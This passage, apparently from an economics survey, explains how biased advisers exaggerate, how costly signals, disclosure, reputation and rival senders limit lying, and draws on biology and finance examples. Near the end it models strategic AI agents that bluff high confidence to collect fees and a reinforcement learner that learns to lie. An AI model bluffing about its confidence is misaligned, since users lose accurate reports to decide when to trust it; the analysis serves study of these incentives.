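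A biased adviser could not sustain universal honesty with sophisticated clients, however, so it is a demanding standard. The best that she and such clients could manage at this bias was the two-interval equilibrium, where her loss was 0.0496. Compared with that equilibrium, she gains from the presence of literal clients as long as they make up more than about 23 per cent of all clients. Sophisticated clients also gain, because they now learn the exact state, but literal clients are worse off. At q = 0.5 a literal client's loss is 0.0576, compared with 0.0352 for a client in the two-interval equilibrium. Kartik and colleagues note that other equilibria, in which some states share a message, may be better for the sender and worse for sophisticated clients.

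Their results also cover clients who suspect exaggeration but don't correct for all of it. In the quadratic case, subtracting a fixed amount from every report doesn't protect such clients. If they subtract 0.10, the adviser's inflation rises from 0.24 to 0.34, and they still act 0.24 too high. Senders may also inflate reports when no receiver takes them literally, because it is enough for the sender to think the receiver might, so an inflated report is weak evidence that anyone has believed it.

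### One client or a whole market

The loss of b²(1 − q)/q applies to an adviser who faces one client and doesn't know which kind he is. A stock analyst who publishes a forecast may care only about the market's average response. Kartik and colleagues show that, like the adviser, she inflates by b/q, but she gets exactly the average she wants, however few investors are literal. With b = 0.12 and one investor in ten literal, she inflates by 1.2. Nine investors act on the truth and the tenth acts 1.2 too high, so the average is 0.12 too high. Exaggeration always benefits this sender, though she has to inflate more when fewer investors are literal.

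Kartik and colleagues use this result to explain why a regulator might force financial firms to separate research from investment banking. If all investors were sophisticated, a firm's bias would only make its research less credible, so the firm would have reason to remove the bias itself. A firm that profits from investors who take its forecasts literally may not remove it unless forced to. Compulsory separation would protect these investors without affecting those who already correct for the exaggeration.

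### When the scale has a top

A sender can exaggerate by b/q in every state only if reports can go that far above the state. Kartik and colleagues assume that states and messages have no upper limit, which may be reasonable for share prices but not for a five-star rating. With b = 0.12 and q = 0.5, the sender would have to report 1.14 for a product of quality 0.9, which is above the top of the scale. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, point out that a limit on states alone does not prevent full revelation, because every state could still have its own message if literal clients would act on impossibly high reports. Ottaviani and Squintani instead assume that a literal client treats any report above the top of the scale as the top.

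This removes the adviser's only reason not to exaggerate further. She stopped at b/q because literal clients were already overshooting her ideal action, and a larger report would have increased the overshoot. If quality is above 0.88, her ideal action is above 1, so even the highest report can't make a literal client overshoot it. Ottaviani and Squintani construct an equilibrium in which the sender reveals low states, inflating each by b/q, and pools high states into intervals. In the example, reports reach the top of the scale when quality is 0.76, so pooling has to begin at or below that quality.

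They show that this equilibrium exists when the bias is small enough compared with the length of the scale and the share of literal clients. It also requires a sophisticated client who receives an unused high report to conclude that the state is the lowest possible. As the scale grows with the bias fixed, the pooled states become a negligible part of it, so the result for unlimited messages is a good approximation on a long scale. Kartik finds a similar pattern when lying is costly, where low states send separate messages and the highest states pool.

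When more clients take advice literally, the adviser reveals more of the scale exactly. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that teaching literal clients about biased advice can reduce the information everyone gets, whereas reducing the adviser's bias increases it.

### Profit from clients who correct for exaggeration

An adviser can gain from exaggerating even to a fully sophisticated client if the client has only two options. In another of Smith's examples, the client must either buy (an action of 1) or not buy (an action of 0). Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and he should buy if he expects it to be above 0.5. An adviser with a bias of b = 0.12 wants a sale whenever quality is above 0.38. If she says "buy" in exactly those cases, average quality when she says it is 0.69, so he follows her advice. He buys 62 per cent of the time, although he would buy only half the time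 if he knew the quality. He understands her rule but can't compensate by buying slightly less. The same argument works for any bias below 0.5. Above that, she wants a sale whatever the quality, so he ignores her advice.

The adviser also profits from clients who adapt slowly, though this is inferred from the formula for her best reply, not proved. Suppose that in each round sophisticated clients subtract whatever she added in the previous round, and that she considers only the current round. With b = 0.12 and half of the clients literal, her losses are as follows.

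| Round | Sophisticated clients subtract | Adviser adds | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.0081 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.225 | 0.0110 |
| Limit | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.0144 |

The sender does better in every round than she would if everyone were honest, but her advantage shrinks each time. If no client took her messages literally and all of them stayed one round behind her, she would always get her ideal action by adding another 0.12 each round, until she reached the end of the scale.

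Clients may also know that the adviser exaggerates but misjudge her bias. Suppose they think it is B and therefore subtract B/q from her reports. Her best reply gives her an expected loss of B²(1 − q)/q, which depends on the bias they attribute to her, not her actual bias. If her bias is 0.12 but they think it is 0.05, and half of them are literal, her loss falls from 0.0144 to 0.0025. If she has no bias but they think it is 0.12, she adds 0.12 to her reports to partly offset their correction and still loses 0.0144. This too is an inference from the quadratic model, and it assumes that she knows what they think and that they never learn her true bias from experience.

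A receiver can be unsure of the sender's bias without misjudging it. Kartik and colleagues discuss a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the sender may or may not be biased and the receiver knows only the odds. In a two-message equilibrium, biased senders give higher recommendations than unbiased ones, but because the receiver has the odds right, his actions are correct on average across the two kinds of sender.

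## How do costs and checkable evidence limit false signals?

The adviser's guarantee was credible because it cost her more on a bad product than on a good one. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out how such a signal operates when workers know their own ability but employers don't.

### Schooling as a signal

In Spence's model, less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2, and employers pay each worker the output they expect from her. Workers can buy any amount of schooling, y, which costs a less able worker y and a more able one y/2 but doesn't change what either produces. Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least y* units of schooling produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1. Workers then buy either y* or nothing, because buying less than y* wouldn't raise their wage and buying more wouldn't raise it any further.

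A less able worker gets 1 without schooling and 2 − y* with it, so she skips schooling if y* is above 1. An abler worker gets 1 without schooling and 2 − y*/2 with it, so she chooses schooling if y* is below 2. Any threshold y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and each new worker's output matches what employers expected.

Schooling can separate the two groups only if it costs them different amounts. If it cost both groups y, the threshold would have to be both above 1 to keep the less able out and below 1 to attract the abler. A suitable amount of schooling must also be available. If the only course on offer were three units long, it would cost an abler worker 1.5 to raise her wage by 1, and nobody would take it.

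A signal that costs every sender the same can still separate senders who gain different amounts from being believed, because the cost matters only relative to the benefit. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) studies the Sir Philip Sidney game, a standard biological case in which a young animal, such as a chick, signals to a parent that it needs food. Suppose the food is worth 0.8 to a needy chick and 0.3 to a healthy one. Either chick also loses 0.15 if the parent gives up the food, because it is related to the parent. The needy chick then gains 0.65 overall and the healthy one 0.15, so a call that costs between 0.15 and 0.65 is worth making only for the needy chick.

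Sorting workers by schooling can leave everyone worse off. If half of the workers are abler and nobody buys schooling, everyone earns 1.5. With a schooling threshold of 1.2, the less able earn 1 and the abler are left with 1.4 after paying for school. An abler worker can't do better by skipping school, because employers would take her for a less able one. Abler workers gain only if they are scarce enough. If they make up a fifth of the workforce, everyone would earn 1.2 without schooling, so 1.4 is an improvement. Spence accepts that sorting may also be valuable if it puts the right people in the right jobs, but a higher threshold adds cost without sorting anyone better. The same problem appears in biology. Quanta Magazine (2013) describes a 1997 result by Carl Bergstrom and colleagues in which honest signalling is such a burden that signallers and receivers would both be better off if the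 signal had never evolved.

### Many equilibria and the intuitive criterion

A threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than a threshold of 1.1, but it can persist because nobody gets 1.5 units of schooling, so employers never discover that they are wrong about workers who would. With equal numbers of abler and less able workers, there are also pooling equilibria, in which everyone gets the same amount of schooling. In one, nobody gets any. In another, everyone gets 0.4 units because employers would assume that anyone with less was less able. That schooling costs every worker something and gives employers no information. Spence also shows that men and women with the same abilities could settle on different thresholds. If the threshold were 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, proving her ability would cost an abler woman 0.95, compared with 0.55 for an equally able man.

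The *intuitive criterion*, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987, removes most of these equilibria by restricting what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message. The receiver must rule out any type of sender who would do worse by sending the message than she does in equilibrium, even if she got the best possible response, as long as some other type could gain. Suppose the threshold is 1.9 and a worker has 1.2 units. A less able worker gets 1 in equilibrium and could get at most 0.8 by buying 1.2 units. An abler worker gets 1.05 and could get 1.4. The employer should therefore conclude that this worker is abler and pay her 2. But then all abler workers would buy 1.2 units instead of 1.9, so the equilibrium fails. The same argument eliminates every threshold above 1.

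It also eliminates pooling. If everyone earns 1.5 without schooling, a less able worker who bought 0.8 units would end up with at most 1.2, while an abler one could get 1.6. Wagner (2013) notes in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* that the only outcome left is separation at a threshold of exactly 1, the least schooling that deters the less able. Such tests eliminated no outcomes when messages were free.

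The criterion gives this answer whatever the proportions of the two groups, which is hard to accept in extreme cases. If 99 workers in 100 were abler, pooling without schooling would pay everyone 1.99. The outcome that survives the criterion would leave the abler workers with 1.5 and the others with 1, and the schooling would only serve to identify the one worker in 100 who is less able.

### What deters a false signal

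A sender can stay honest because a false signal would bring a penalty, which she avoids by never sending one. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that honest signals therefore don't have to be wasteful. Many biologists had thought they did, based on Amotz Zahavi's *handicap principle*, which Alan Grafen put in mathematical form in 1990. The principle explains the peacock's tail as a reliable sign of quality because only a high-quality male can bear such a burden.

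In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true quality without harm but dies if it signals a higher one, so every animal signals its true quality and is unharmed. Spence's model also allows honest signals at almost no cost. If a unit of schooling costs a less able worker a₁ and an abler one a₂, the lowest schooling threshold that separates them is 1/a₁, and an abler worker pays a₂/a₁ to reach it. She pays 0.5 in the original example, but she would pay only 0.01 if schooling were a hundred times as costly for the less able as for the abler.

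Costs can also rise smoothly. A sender then has no reason to overstate or understate if, at the truth, the cost of claiming slightly more rises exactly as fast as the benefit of seeming slightly better. This condition fixes the slope of the cost at the truth but not its level. The cost can stay near zero for lower claims and start rising steeply only close to the truth, and Lachmann and colleagues find that a sharper bend lowers the cost of an honest signal.

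Costs in nature don't always work this way. A begging call may attract predators whether or not the chick is hungry, so the needy chick in the earlier example has to bear a cost of at least 0.15 to be believed. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality when she chooses him, so the burden of growing and carrying the tail has to deter exaggeration. The black bib of a male sparrow, which advertises fighting ability, takes very few resources to grow. Other sparrows can test a male by fighting him, and they attack those whose bibs exaggerate their ability. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect costly signals where interests conflict and receivers can't verify the claim, and cheap signals elsewhere. These cheap signals have to be easy to read, though, because a sparrow whose honest bib looks too large will also be attacked.

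*The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* (Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, 2014) describes costly signalling theory as predicting that signals are too costly to fake, so its supporters can accept that some honest signals cost little. *One problem, too many solutions* finds infinitely many honest equilibria in a well-known model of begging chicks, and in some of them the cost of signalling is negative for some of the chicks. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, want to drop the emphasis on cost altogether. In an article from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, Zachar says the real question is what a particular sender would have to give up to fake the signal.

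The disagreement affects what field biologists should measure. According to Kane and Zollman, some studies have found the high costs that the handicap principle predicts and others have not. But the size of the cost to honest signallers doesn't show whether costs deter cheating. Lachmann and colleagues recommend measuring what an animal would lose by departing from its usual signal. This probably requires an experimenter to alter the signal, since few animals will do so on their own.

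### Partly honest signals

A signal that costs too little to separate abler workers from less able ones can still carry some information. Wagner reduces Spence's job market to one course of schooling. Suppose half of the workers are abler, and the course costs an abler worker 0.3 and a less able one 0.6. Some employers ignore the course and pay everyone 1.5. The others trust it, paying 2 to workers who have taken it and 1 to the rest. If all employers trusted the course, every less able worker would take it, because she would have 1.4 after paying for it, instead of 1. Employers would then do better to ignore the course, but if they all ignored it, nobody would take it.

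In the *hybrid equilibrium*, all of the abler workers and half of the less able ones take the course, and 60 per cent of employers trust it. A less able worker is indifferent because the course costs her 0.6 and gives her a 60 per cent chance of a wage that is higher by 1. Employers are indifferent too, because trusting the course means overpaying a quarter of all workers by 1, while ignoring it means misjudging every worker by 0.5, and these are equally bad when losses are squared. Two-thirds of the workers who took the course are abler, compared with half of all workers. The adviser who called half of her bad products "good" followed the same rule, so this signal also removes 0.31 of the uncertainty.

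The rate of faking depends on Wagner's restriction to two wage rules. If employers could pay workers who took the course a wage equal to their average output, two-thirds of the less able would take it. That wage would be 1.6, which again leaves the less able indifferent between taking the course and skipping it.

In *Between cheap and costly signals*, Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013) propose that partly honest signalling could explain animal communication without large signal costs. They consider this explanation at least as plausible as the traditional costly-signalling account, and they argue that most of the field evidence for costly signalling doesn't distinguish between the two.

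In a hybrid equilibrium, the less able workers have no positive reason to fake at exactly the required rate, so the equilibrium may look fragile. Wagner therefore studied how populations of workers and employers would change over time. In the *replicator dynamic*, which can represent imitation or natural selection, strategies that do better than average spread. When few workers fake, trusting employers do well and become more common. Faking then becomes worthwhile and spreads until employers become less trusting, after which it declines. Near the equilibrium, the population circles it without settling. Wagner also examined the *best-response dynamic*, in which a few agents at a time switch to whatever strategy is currently best. Under this dynamic, the population settles at the hybrid equilibrium. In both cases, he found that populations with random starting points were more likely to reach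 hybrid outcomes than pooling or separation.

These results depend on how the agents learn. A slight change to the imitation rule can turn the cycles in the replicator dynamic into inward or outward spirals. Wagner also cites work by Jacobsen and colleagues on agents with limited memories and some randomness in their choices. Whenever separation is possible, those agents spend almost all their time in the long run at the separating equilibrium with the lowest signaling costs.

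Honest and partly honest signalling are also difficult to compare in Wagner's market because they can't both arise with the same course. Full separation requires a course that costs the less able more than 1, and the hybrid equilibrium requires one that costs them less than 1. Kane and Zollman got around this by giving the chick two calls, one with a high enough cost for full honesty and one with too low a cost for it. They concluded that evolution should lead to partly honest use of the low-cost call far more often than to honest use of the high-cost call or to no communication.

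Full honesty rarely evolved even without that competition. Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which a single costly call could support full honesty, and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the versions, hardly any populations became honest. Partial honesty seldom evolved when the call cost almost nothing. Because they drew the costs and benefits at random, these frequencies show how often each outcome arose across a range of possible games, not how common it is among real animals.

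### When lying has a price

The costs discussed so far come from actions, such as going to school, that have no literal meaning. In Kartik's model, the sender's cost instead depends on how far her claim is from the truth. In his main example, the adviser has the quadratic payoffs used earlier, but claiming m when the state is t also lowers her payoff by k(m − t)². The number k measures how costly lying is, whether because of audits, the work of falsifying accounts or her own dislike of lying. The chance of meeting a client who takes claims literally has a similar effect.

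Suppose the client can work back from each claim to the state. Let m(t) be the adviser's claim in state t, and suppose she imitates a state that is higher by a tiny amount ε. This moves the client's action towards her ideal and saves her 2bε. It also raises her claim by m′(t)ε, where m′(t) is the slope of m, and so adds 2k(m(t) − t)m′(t)ε to the cost of lying. In equilibrium the two amounts must be equal, so

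m′(t) = b / (k(m(t) − t)).

She therefore has to exaggerate in every state above 0. If she told the exact truth, a very small lie would cost her almost nothing and would still improve the client's action from her point of view. In state 0 she can be truthful, because there is no lower state from which to distinguish herself. With that starting point, the solution is that a claim of m exaggerates the state by

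(b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b)).

The exaggeration rises quickly from zero and levels off near b/k. With b = 0.12 and k = 1, the adviser claims 0.20 when the state is 0.10, and 0.50 when it is 0.38. The client knows the formula, so he can recover the state from her claim. The adviser still can't gain by being candid, because if she claimed 0.38 when the state was 0.38, the client would think it was 0.27.

Near the top of the scale, the adviser again cannot inflate her claims enough, since a product of quality 0.88 would already require a claim of 1. She stops making separate claims at 0.83 and claims 1 for every product above that quality. The client responds with 0.92, the middle of that range. At the cutoff, the adviser is indifferent between claiming 0.95, which reveals the product's quality, and claiming 1, which has a higher lying cost but makes the product look better than it is. Kartik proves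 that some pooling remains however costly lying is, although the pool shrinks as k grows.

The following figures come from applying Kartik's formulas at b = 0.12. The adviser's loss includes what she pays for lying.

| Cost of lying, k | States the client learns exactly | Client's expected loss | Adviser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (two intervals) | none | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| 0.01 | none | 0.0352 | 0.0529 |
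| 0.25 | below 0.56 | 0.0070 | 0.0443 |
| 1 | below 0.83 | 0.0004 | 0.0269 |
| 4 | below 0.95 | under 0.0001 | 0.0179 |

A very small cost of lying only adds waste. At k = 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser claims 1 for every product. Kartik assumes that she can make the same claim in several ways, such as "it is perfect" and "believe me, it is perfect". These cost her the same, so her choice between them is cheap talk and can divide the products into the same two intervals as before. As the cost of lying approaches zero, the information she conveys approaches what cheap talk can convey, and her literal claims become as inflated as the scale allows.

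Larger penalties for lying help both parties. At k = 1, the adviser exaggerates and is penalized in nearly every state, but her total loss, including the penalty, is still little more than half of what it was when lying carried no penalty. She gains because the client can act on much more precise information. She would therefore accept such a penalty if she had to choose before seeing the product.

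The client could also let the adviser choose the action, which would give him a loss of b², or 0.0144. This is better for him than cheap talk, but worse than listening to her once k reaches 0.25. Kartik's numerical results indicate that listening is better than delegating at any bias when k is at least 0.25.

### Why silence gives a sender away

When a product could only be good or bad, a missing certificate showed that it was bad. With many levels of quality, the client can make the same inference in steps. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the adviser has a certificate that proves it, and she always wants the client's estimate to be higher. If every adviser stayed silent, the client would assume 0.5, so anyone with a product above 0.5 would show the certificate. The client would then take silence to mean an average of 0.25, so those above 0.25 would show theirs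 too. The figure halves with each step until only an adviser with the worst possible product has no reason to disclose. Economists call this process *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the study of such disclosure in separate 1981 papers.

Vagueness fails for the same reason. If the adviser proves only that quality is between 0.3 and 0.9, the client assumes it is 0.3, because the adviser would have proved it was higher if she could. The client only needs to know that she could have shown him more, so this works without penalties or any information of his own.

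Unravelling and babbling can both arise when the adviser always wants a higher action, and Kartik connects them by letting her remain silent at no cost in his model of costly lying. In the equilibria he constructs, the client interprets silence as the lowest quality, so an adviser with anything better to report makes a claim, whatever the cost of lying. When that cost is almost zero, every adviser claims the highest quality and the client learns nothing, but when it is very high, nearly all claims are close to the truth. Buyers may therefore learn no more when every seller publishes a quality score than when none does, unless the scores are hard to falsify.

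Unravelling can also stop partway. Suppose that showing the certificate costs the adviser 0.1, and that she discloses only above some cutoff. If she stays silent, the client's estimate is half the cutoff. Disclosing a product exactly at the cutoff would therefore raise his estimate by half the cutoff. This gain must equal the cost of 0.1, so the cutoff is 0.2 and she hides products below it. When she is silent, the client knows that the product is below 0.2, but he can't tell whether it is worth 0.19 or nothing.

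An adviser can also withhold unfavorable evidence when the client can't tell whether she has any. Suppose one adviser in four never received a certificate and can't prove that she didn't. Those who have one now show it only if quality is above one-third. Half of all advisers are then silent. Half of the silent advisers have no certificate, and the average quality of their products is 0.5. The other half are hiding products whose quality averages one-sixth. The client's best estimate after silence is therefore one-third, the same estimate an adviser at the cutoff would get by disclosing. If only one adviser in a hundred lacked a certificate, the cutoff would fall to about 0.09, so fewer low-quality products would stay hidden.

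Finally, unravelling requires clients to draw the right conclusion from silence. If half of them assume that an undisclosed product is average, and the adviser cares about the average response, she again hides every product below one-third. She tells clients nothing false, but the trusting half estimate the hidden products at one-half, while the others correctly estimate them at one-sixth.

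## When do repeated dealings and punishment make honesty pay?

A client who deals with the same adviser repeatedly can punish a lie by ignoring her later advice. Suppose the adviser who earns 1 on every sale now assesses a new product each period, which is good or bad with equal probability. She sells nothing without the client's trust. With it, honest advice sells the good half of the products, so his trust is worth v = 0.5 per period to her. Calling a bad product good earns her g = 1 immediately, but the client discovers the lie with probability p, and if he does, he ignores her from then on.

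The adviser values income in the next period at δ times income now, income in the period after that at δ², and so on. Losing the client's trust therefore costs her

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ),

and the threat deters the lie if

g ≤ pδv/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, she loses 4.5 if the client stops trusting her, so he has to discover at least 1/4.5 of her lies, or about 22 per cent, to deter her from lying. The same condition rules out a long run of lies, because she faces the same gain and risk after each undiscovered lie. The client's threat to stop trusting her is credible because babbling, in which he ignores her uninformative messages, is always an equilibrium.

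Honesty is much easier to sustain when the parties' interests are closer. An adviser with quadratic payoffs and a bias of 0.12 gains only 0.0144 by exaggerating to a client who believes her, while babbling would raise her expected loss by 0.0833 in every later period. She can therefore reveal the exact state in a lasting relationship, though not in a single meeting.

| Weight on the next period, δ | Detection needed, adviser on commission | Detection needed, adviser with b = 0.12 |
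|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | 17% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 4.3% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.2% |

But the last column may overstate how well the client does, because small exaggerations are harder to detect. If he later learns a product's quality only to within 0.2, he will often miss an exaggeration of 0.12.

He may also mistake bad luck for a lie. Suppose one good product in ten breaks down, and he stops listening to the adviser on commission after any breakdown. She expects to lose his trust eventually even if she is honest, so his trust is worth less to her. For honesty to pay, at least 32 per cent of bad products must then break down, up from 22 per cent. He could forgive her after a while, but a shorter punishment deters less. Even if he discovered every lie and never blamed her wrongly, he would have to ignore her for at least three periods to make a lie unprofitable at δ =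 0.9.

An audit with a fine can deter lying even without future dealings. If an auditor discovers a lie with probability p and the fine is F, lying isn't profitable when the gain g ≤ pF. At a detection rate of 22 per cent, a fine of 4.5 deters lying as much as the loss of trust did. If the auditor catches only one lie in a hundred, the fine has to be 100 times the gain, which the adviser may be unable to pay. If she faces both the fine and the loss of trust, the condition becomes g ≤ p(F + δv/(1 − δ)). Unlike the lying costs considered earlier, a flat fine doesn't grow with the size of the lie, so an adviser who has decided to lie might as well tell the most profitable lie.

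### Building a reputation and spending it

The deterrence condition assumes there is always another period. If both parties know which period is the last, the adviser on commission will lie in that period and the client will ignore her. She then has no trust to lose in the period before, so she lies there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

Trust can survive even when the dealings have a known end, if the client is unsure of the sender's motives. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied senders who may be friends or enemies and who can show they are reliable only through their actions. An enemy may therefore give accurate information for a time to become credible, and later exploit her reputation.

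A two-round example shows when an enemy tells the truth at first so that she can lie later. Suppose the client thinks the sender is more likely to be a friend than an enemy, and friends always tell the truth. An enemy gains the amount at stake if she misleads him, loses it if he acts on the truth, and gets nothing if he ignores her. The stake is 1 in the first round and 3 in the second, and she multiplies second-round payoffs by 0.9 because they come later. If she lies at once, she gains 1 and he never listens again. If she tells the truth first and lies later, she gets −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so she waits. If the second stake were 2, waiting would give her only 0.8, so she would lie at once. When she waits, the client can't learn her motives from her first report, because friends and enemies both tell the truth in that round. A record of honesty on small matters is therefore weak evidence of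 what a sender will do when a lot is at stake.

### Why an honest adviser may lie

Sobel assumed that the friendly sender tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, dropped this assumption and found that concern for her reputation can make her lie too. In his model, an adviser sees an imperfect signal of whether the state is 0 or 1 and advises a client, who then acts. The adviser is either independent, with exactly the client's preferences, or biased, always wanting a higher action. After acting, the client learns the true state and revises his opinion of the adviser, and they play a second and final round.

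Suppose the signal is right three times in four, the client thinks both kinds of adviser are equally likely, and the biased kind always reports 1. If independent advisers report honestly, the client updates his probability that his adviser is independent as follows.

| The adviser reports | The state turns out to be | Estimate that she is independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | falls from 0.50 to 0.43 |
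| 1 | 0 | falls from 0.50 to 0.20 |
| 0 | either | rises from 0.50 to 1 |

An adviser who reports 1 loses reputation even when she is right, because every biased adviser would have reported 1 and only three-quarters of the independent ones would have. An independent adviser who sees a 1 therefore has to choose between helping the client now and being believed later. Even if she doesn't value reputation for its own sake, she wants the client to make good decisions in the second round too, and he will discount her advice if he thinks she is biased.

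In this example, if the biased adviser weights the two rounds equally, Morris's formulas imply that independent advisers stay honest unless the second decision matters about 12 times as much as the first, so the effect needn't be common. But Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough, the first round conveys no information at all. As independent advisers report 0 more often, a report of 0 gives the client less information, so falsely reporting it does less damage to the client's current decision. Reporting 1 also becomes more suspicious, and biased advisers lose their reason to do it. A stronger wish to look independent therefore leads to babbling, whereas in Spence's job market a stronger wish to stand out would have made separation easier.

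Morris weighs this loss against two benefits of letting the client learn about his adviser: biased advisers sometimes restrain themselves, and the client finds out whom to trust in the second round. Any of the three effects can dominate. The result also depends on the client knowing which way a biased adviser leans and on the adviser's signal being imperfect. If the adviser always knew the state, the client could treat any false report as proof of bias, and an adviser who cared enough about the second round would tell the truth.

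### When only trust produces evidence

In Morris's model the client always learns the truth, but in practice he often learns it only if he follows the advice, because nobody finds out how a product he didn't buy would have performed. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, include this limit in a two-round model of a user and an AI agent. The agent knows its chance of success on a task and reports either high or low confidence. The user then either does the task himself or pays the agent a fee, which it keeps even if it fails. Some agents are honest and others report whatever earns the most. Agents also differ in ability, so a failure may be due to a bluff, low ability or bad luck.

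Universal honesty is not an equilibrium here. If the user expected every agent to be honest, he would never take a failure as a sign of dishonesty, so a strategic agent could safely claim high confidence on a task it expected to fail.

How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on its reputation with the user, who delegates a task only if the agent reports high confidence. If its reputation would survive a failure, the agent claims high confidence on every task, however much it values the future. If one failure would end the user's trust, it bluffs every time only when the current fee is worth more to it than the next fee multiplied by the probability of failing. This is the deterrence condition with one future round, where the user detects bluffing through failure. A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks, because if it never did, the user would blame failures on luck and keep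 trusting it. It bluffs more often when the user trusts it more, but further patience changes only how often the user forgives a failure. Strategic agents can also understate their confidence in equilibrium, but only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority.

### Comparing reports with known frequencies

A client can sometimes detect distortion without learning any product's true quality. If qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, honest reports average 0.5, and the average of 100 honest reports would seldom be more than 0.06 away from that. An adviser who adds 0.12 to each report will average about 0.62.

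*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) turns this comparison into a rule. In one example, two people have to make many yes-or-no decisions together, and each is known to feel strongly on half of them. In a single vote, each would claim to feel strongly whether or not it was true. The rule requires each person to claim strong feelings on exactly half of the decisions, and then treats those claims as true. Each person therefore does best to save the claims for the decisions they care about most.

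The quota removes most of the biased adviser's temptation to lie for the same reason. Suppose she has two products, of quality 0.3 and 0.8, and must report one 0.3 and one 0.8. If she reports truthfully and the client acts on her reports, each action misses her ideal by 0.12 and her total loss is 0.03. If she swaps the reports, her loss is 0.53. She would like both numbers to be higher, but the quota doesn't allow that.

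Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked decisions grows, outcomes approach those that truthful reports would produce. With few decisions, the quota itself forces some false reports. If an adviser must call exactly half of her products good and each has an even chance of being good, she has to mislabel about 12 per cent of them on average when there are 10 products, and 4 per cent when there are 100. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the original bound on how many lies remain. The corrected bound is looser, but the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

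The theorem needs many independent decisions, known frequencies and a target outcome that cannot be improved for everyone at once. If the share of good products has risen to 60 per cent, for example, a quota of 50 per cent forces an honest adviser to lie. The theorem also concerns people who report their own preferences, whereas an adviser's information matters to the client as well. In such cases, Jackson and Sonnenschein find that a nearly truthful equilibrium still exists, though there may be others that are far from truthful.

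Frequencies also can't reveal a reversal. A hostile adviser who reports 0.8 for every 0.2 and 0.2 for every 0.8 produces the same distribution as an honest one. A quota therefore works only on senders who, like the biased adviser, want higher actions in higher states. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) addresses the related problem of earning a reputation for acting in the right circumstances. It takes an example from Schelling, in which a gunman who threatens to shoot someone for taking a step can deter them only if they also believe his promise not to shoot if they stay put.

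In Renault, Solan and Vieille (2013), *Dynamic sender–receiver games*, each state can depend on the one before, as when one good product tends to follow another. They show that for very patient players, the possible equilibrium payoffs depend only on how often each state occurs in the long run. The receiver must get at least what he could secure for himself, and the sender must have no incentive to misreport. In a working version, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2010), *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, either babbling is the only equilibrium, or a slight change to the game makes it possible to reach every equilibrium payoff with a sender who reveals the true state in most rounds. Both results concern the limit of extreme patience, so they guarantee little when a client and adviser will meet only ten times.

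### Setting senders against each other

A client who can't check an adviser may be able to ask another one. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied two advisers who both know the state and speak in turn. If both want a higher action than the client does, he gains nothing by consulting the second, who has no reason to correct a small exaggeration that suits her too. If the advisers are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, although a single round of advice still can't reveal everything. Adding a chance to rebut can lead to full revelation if neither adviser is too biased. Proposals to have language models debate before a judge are based on a similar hope that rebuttal will bring out the truth.

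Letting the advisers speak at the same time changes the result. Suppose both are biased upward and the client acts on the lower of their two reports. If one tells the truth, the other can't raise the action by exaggerating, so she may as well be truthful too. But both would gain by agreeing beforehand to exaggerate by the same amount. Honest advisers who observe quality with small errors would also give different reports, and the client would then act on the lower one.

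Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that two advisers can reveal everything, however large their biases, when the state has more than one part. Suppose a product has a durability score and a safety score. One adviser wants the client to overestimate durability but has no bias about safety, and the other is biased about safety but not durability. The client asks the first only about safety and the second only about durability. Each adviser then influences only the client's estimate of the score they have no bias about, so neither has a reason to lie.

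The method also works when an adviser's bias affects both scores. If she wants both overestimated equally, the client can ask her how much they differ. The method fails if both advisers' biases lie along the same line, because the client can then trust them only on the same question. The client must also know the direction of each bias, and the advisers must not collude.

### What a learner needs in order to respond to punishment

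The adviser in these models foresees what she will lose later by lying. A reinforcement learner has to learn this from its rewards, and it may not take later rewards into account. Such an agent usually maximises a sum of present and future rewards, in which a discount factor between 0 and 1 corresponds to δ (Chelărescu, 2021, *Deception in Social Learning*). If the factor is 0, the sender on commission values a lie about a bad product at 1 and the truth at 0, however likely the client is to discover the lie and stop listening. A table that records only the average immediate reward of each message, like the one Condorelli and Furlan simulate, also leaves out later rewards.

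A sender that values future rewards can still learn to lie if it can't observe whether the client trusts it. Suppose it uses Q-learning, which adds the discounted value of the next situation to each immediate reward, and its table distinguishes only good products from bad ones. The next product is equally likely to be good after a lie or an honest report, so both have the same future value in the table. When the client stops listening, rewards fall for every message, and the sender doesn't learn that the lie caused the drop. The table also needs to track whether the client still trusts the sender.

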